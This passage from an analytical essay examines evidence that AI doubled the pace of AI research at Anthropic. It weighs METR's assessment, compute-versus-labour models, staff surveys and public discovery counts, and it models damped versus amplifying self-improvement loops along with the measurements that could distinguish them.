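METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress was twice as fast, the other 20 percent would have brought it to 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Naam's much weaker loop would eventually speed up progress by at most a quarter, which fits only the bottom of METR's range.

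The 80 percent figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But running more experiments also requires more chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in step with AI's help. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

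labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55 percent of the combined effect (measured in logarithms) and compute supplies 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by labour's share gives a direct AI contribution of 44 percent. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute him, because the chips that run experiments are a separate input.

Tadepalli's figure depends on how quickly Anthropic could add chips. If chips were scarce, or Anthropic had to take them from paying customers, research compute would have grown more slowly than labour, and AI would account for more of the speed-up. His distinction still matters for a software-only explosion. In his model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 2.5 times as much of both labour and compute, or 5.3 times as much labour if the number of chips stays the same.

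### What the companies report about themselves

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't show how important each piece of work was. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

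Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Many different curves fit the two data points, 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. A straight line through them reaches 50 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent a year later. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work instead keep multiplying at the same rate, the share is 92 percent in February 2027.

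Counts of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the quality of each line had stayed the same, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported that code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. Nothing in METR's assessment suggests that model progress rose nearly as much.

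Staff also overestimate how much AI helps them, or at least answer a different question. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these emoji votes as very loose evidence. In a broader survey by METR (2026) in May, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They therefore forecast a gain of 25 percent over the next year, smaller than the 54 percent they remembered for the year before, so they did not expect an explosion in their own productivity.

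Another internal Anthropic test, described by Tom's Hardware, has each new model try to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is impressive evidence of better engineering, but a company can't cut the cost of its next model 52-fold by repeating the exercise, because its real training code has already been optimised for years.

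METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes narrower first-hand results published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In May 2025, Google DeepMind credited AlphaEvolve with making one important operation in its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Halving the training time would take about 69 such savings. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a component that made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Both results contribute to the loop, but each is a single improvement, and neither company gave a rate of progress to compare with METR's doubling.

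### Discoveries in public

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush compiled that METR study in August to look in public records for signs that AI had changed the rate of discovery. They used January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might become visible. The table converts some of their counts into annual rates.

| Type of discovery | 2025 | 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
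| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Vulnerabilities in Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| New combinatorics preprints per month | 368 | 743 in July | about 2 times |

The first three rows cover two widely used pieces of internet software and a web browser. The vulnerabilities were often minor, and the number of more severe ones rose less. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45 percent more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months but only 10 percent more that attackers had exploited, although exploitation can lag behind discovery. Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but Cunningham and Rush found this hard to measure. Their data end before September, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science.

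Optimisation showed no clear acceleration. This result matters most for the singularity argument because making algorithms more efficient raises A in the growth equation. Cunningham and Rush examined seven records, including that of the chess engine Stockfish, which kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people and AI systems have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019. AI systems supplied five of the improvements, which made up a fairly small part of the total.

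Optimisation barely changed while security research accelerated sharply, which is puzzling because a computer can easily check results in both. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing them. AI might also be better suited to some kinds of search than others. Or companies may be keeping discoveries about AI training secret, and at least one has limited how much its public models can help with frontier AI development. Secrecy would reconcile the flat public record with METR's finding three months later. But a secret acceleration would leave the same public record as no acceleration, so the public data can neither support nor refute METR's estimate.

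### From a doubling to superintelligence

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that.

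Progress in ability comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because AI may not account for all of the speedup. If software progress depends equally on labour and research compute, and only labour has sped up, then labour has increased by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. The exponents in Tadepalli's model give a similar range of 3.5 to 7.4 times.

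Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, AI may be making researchers about ten times as fast, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The staff reports give this estimate only limited support, because METR regarded the staff polls as very loose evidence, and if research compute grew as Tadepalli suggests, researchers didn't need to be ten times as fast.

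Other informed observers had expected much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast at everything. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Either these sceptics underestimated how much AI helps, or other causes produced more of the acceleration than METR believes.

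Cotra says that if AI keeps improving and speeds up its researchers more each time, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a simple extrapolation could lead to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that the acceleration won't end soon, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Cotra's conclusion also depends on the acceleration compounding, which a year of faster progress does not establish.

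Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", but Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, METR's doubling could fall short of the threshold. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless judged it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

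Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that benchmark gains support such predictions, because the benchmarks consist of the same kind of checkable problem that developers train models on. In a study he cites, AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and often persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

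METR's later work supports him on this point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's set. AI kept improving exponentially on checkable tasks, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in coding, one of the studies in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

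Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. He compares a closed loop of similar agents to a microphone and loudspeaker that produce only noise, because the agents converge on the same tasks and ideas. The worry is reasonable for a loop without people, but Anthropic's loop is not closed, because its researchers choose the problems and external tests show whether a model has improved. METR measured the whole company, including its staff and chips. If such a system speeds up its own progress, that is still recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, whatever one calls the "self". Salvaggio's question becomes more important if the acceleration can continue only when AI takes over the work people do now.

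### One doubling, three kinds of loop

A year of progress at twice the old pace could come from a boost that is already fading, a damped loop approaching a limit, or an amplifying loop. The table shows an example of each, with pace as a multiple of the old rate and progress in years of work at that rate.

| Type of loop | Pace at start of year | Pace at end of year | Progress in that year | Average pace over next 6 months | Progress in next year |
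|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off boost | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Damped loop | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Amplifying loop | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 7.0 |

In the first row, AI's help arrives all at once and then stays constant while ideas get harder to find (β is 0.5, and efficiency previously grew threefold a year). In the second, the loop strength is 0.64, well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and the pace rises towards a limit of about 2.8 times the old rate. In the third, the pace doubles every 6.6 months.

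METR's main analysis can't distinguish between these cases because it only compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after. It would not rule out even a finite-time singularity. If each fixed gain in ability multiplied the pace by a fixed factor, with no minimum generation time, ability could grow at an average of twice the old pace for a year and reach infinity about three months later. Nobody should expect this, but it fits the same average, so the average is little help in predicting what comes next.

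Six more months of data would help distinguish the amplifying loop from the other two, because it would average nearly five times the old pace, far outside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The other two would still be hard to tell apart. At 1.5 and 2.6 times the old pace, both fit in that interval, and half a year of data would probably produce a wider one. Even clear amplification could be temporary, since a reproduction number above 1 can fall again as research gets harder.

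### Measurements that would tell them apart

Researchers could measure the parts of the loop without waiting for the overall pace of research to change. The most direct measurement is how much each new model speeds up research compared with the last one. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams that use the newest model, an older model or none, and have other researchers judge the results without knowing which team produced them. Newer models would add little if AI gave research a one-off boost, but in an amplifying loop each would have to add enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

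Anthropic's staff surveys allow a rough version of the calculation. Engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues used, and a twelvefold gain in October. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a tripling of research productivity would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model scored less than about seven ECI points above the older one. But the surveys were informal and probably asked about different things, so the result is a reason to run the experiment but can't replace it.

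*Generation time* would show whether the acceleration comes from larger gains per model or from more frequent models. Suppose a company used to gain 7 ECI points every six months. It could double its pace by gaining 14 points every six months or 7 points every three. If training and testing a model takes at least six weeks, the second route allows only one more doubling. The first has no such limit, but each further acceleration needs a larger gain per model. Anthropic records when each model becomes available to most of its employees, and Brinsa considers this one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Public release dates are a poor substitute because a model may help with research long before customers can use it.

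Finally, companies could measure *progress at constant compute* by giving several teams the same number of chips for a few months and comparing how much each team reduces the computing power needed to reach a set score. If newer AI models keep producing larger reductions with the same chips, software is amplifying its own progress. If the gains disappear without extra chips, Tadepalli's explanation is closer to the truth, and the loop can't speed up much faster than the supply of computing power grows. The score would have to include judgement-heavy tasks as well as checkable ones, or the result would apply only to a narrow explosion.

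Anthropic already has some of this information, since the material it redacted included its estimates of algorithmic progress. Publishing such figures after a delay would protect some commercial secrets but make the figures less useful as a warning. In the amplifying loop in the table, a one-year delay would mean that the company could make as much progress as it would have made in seven years at the old pace before outsiders saw the evidence.
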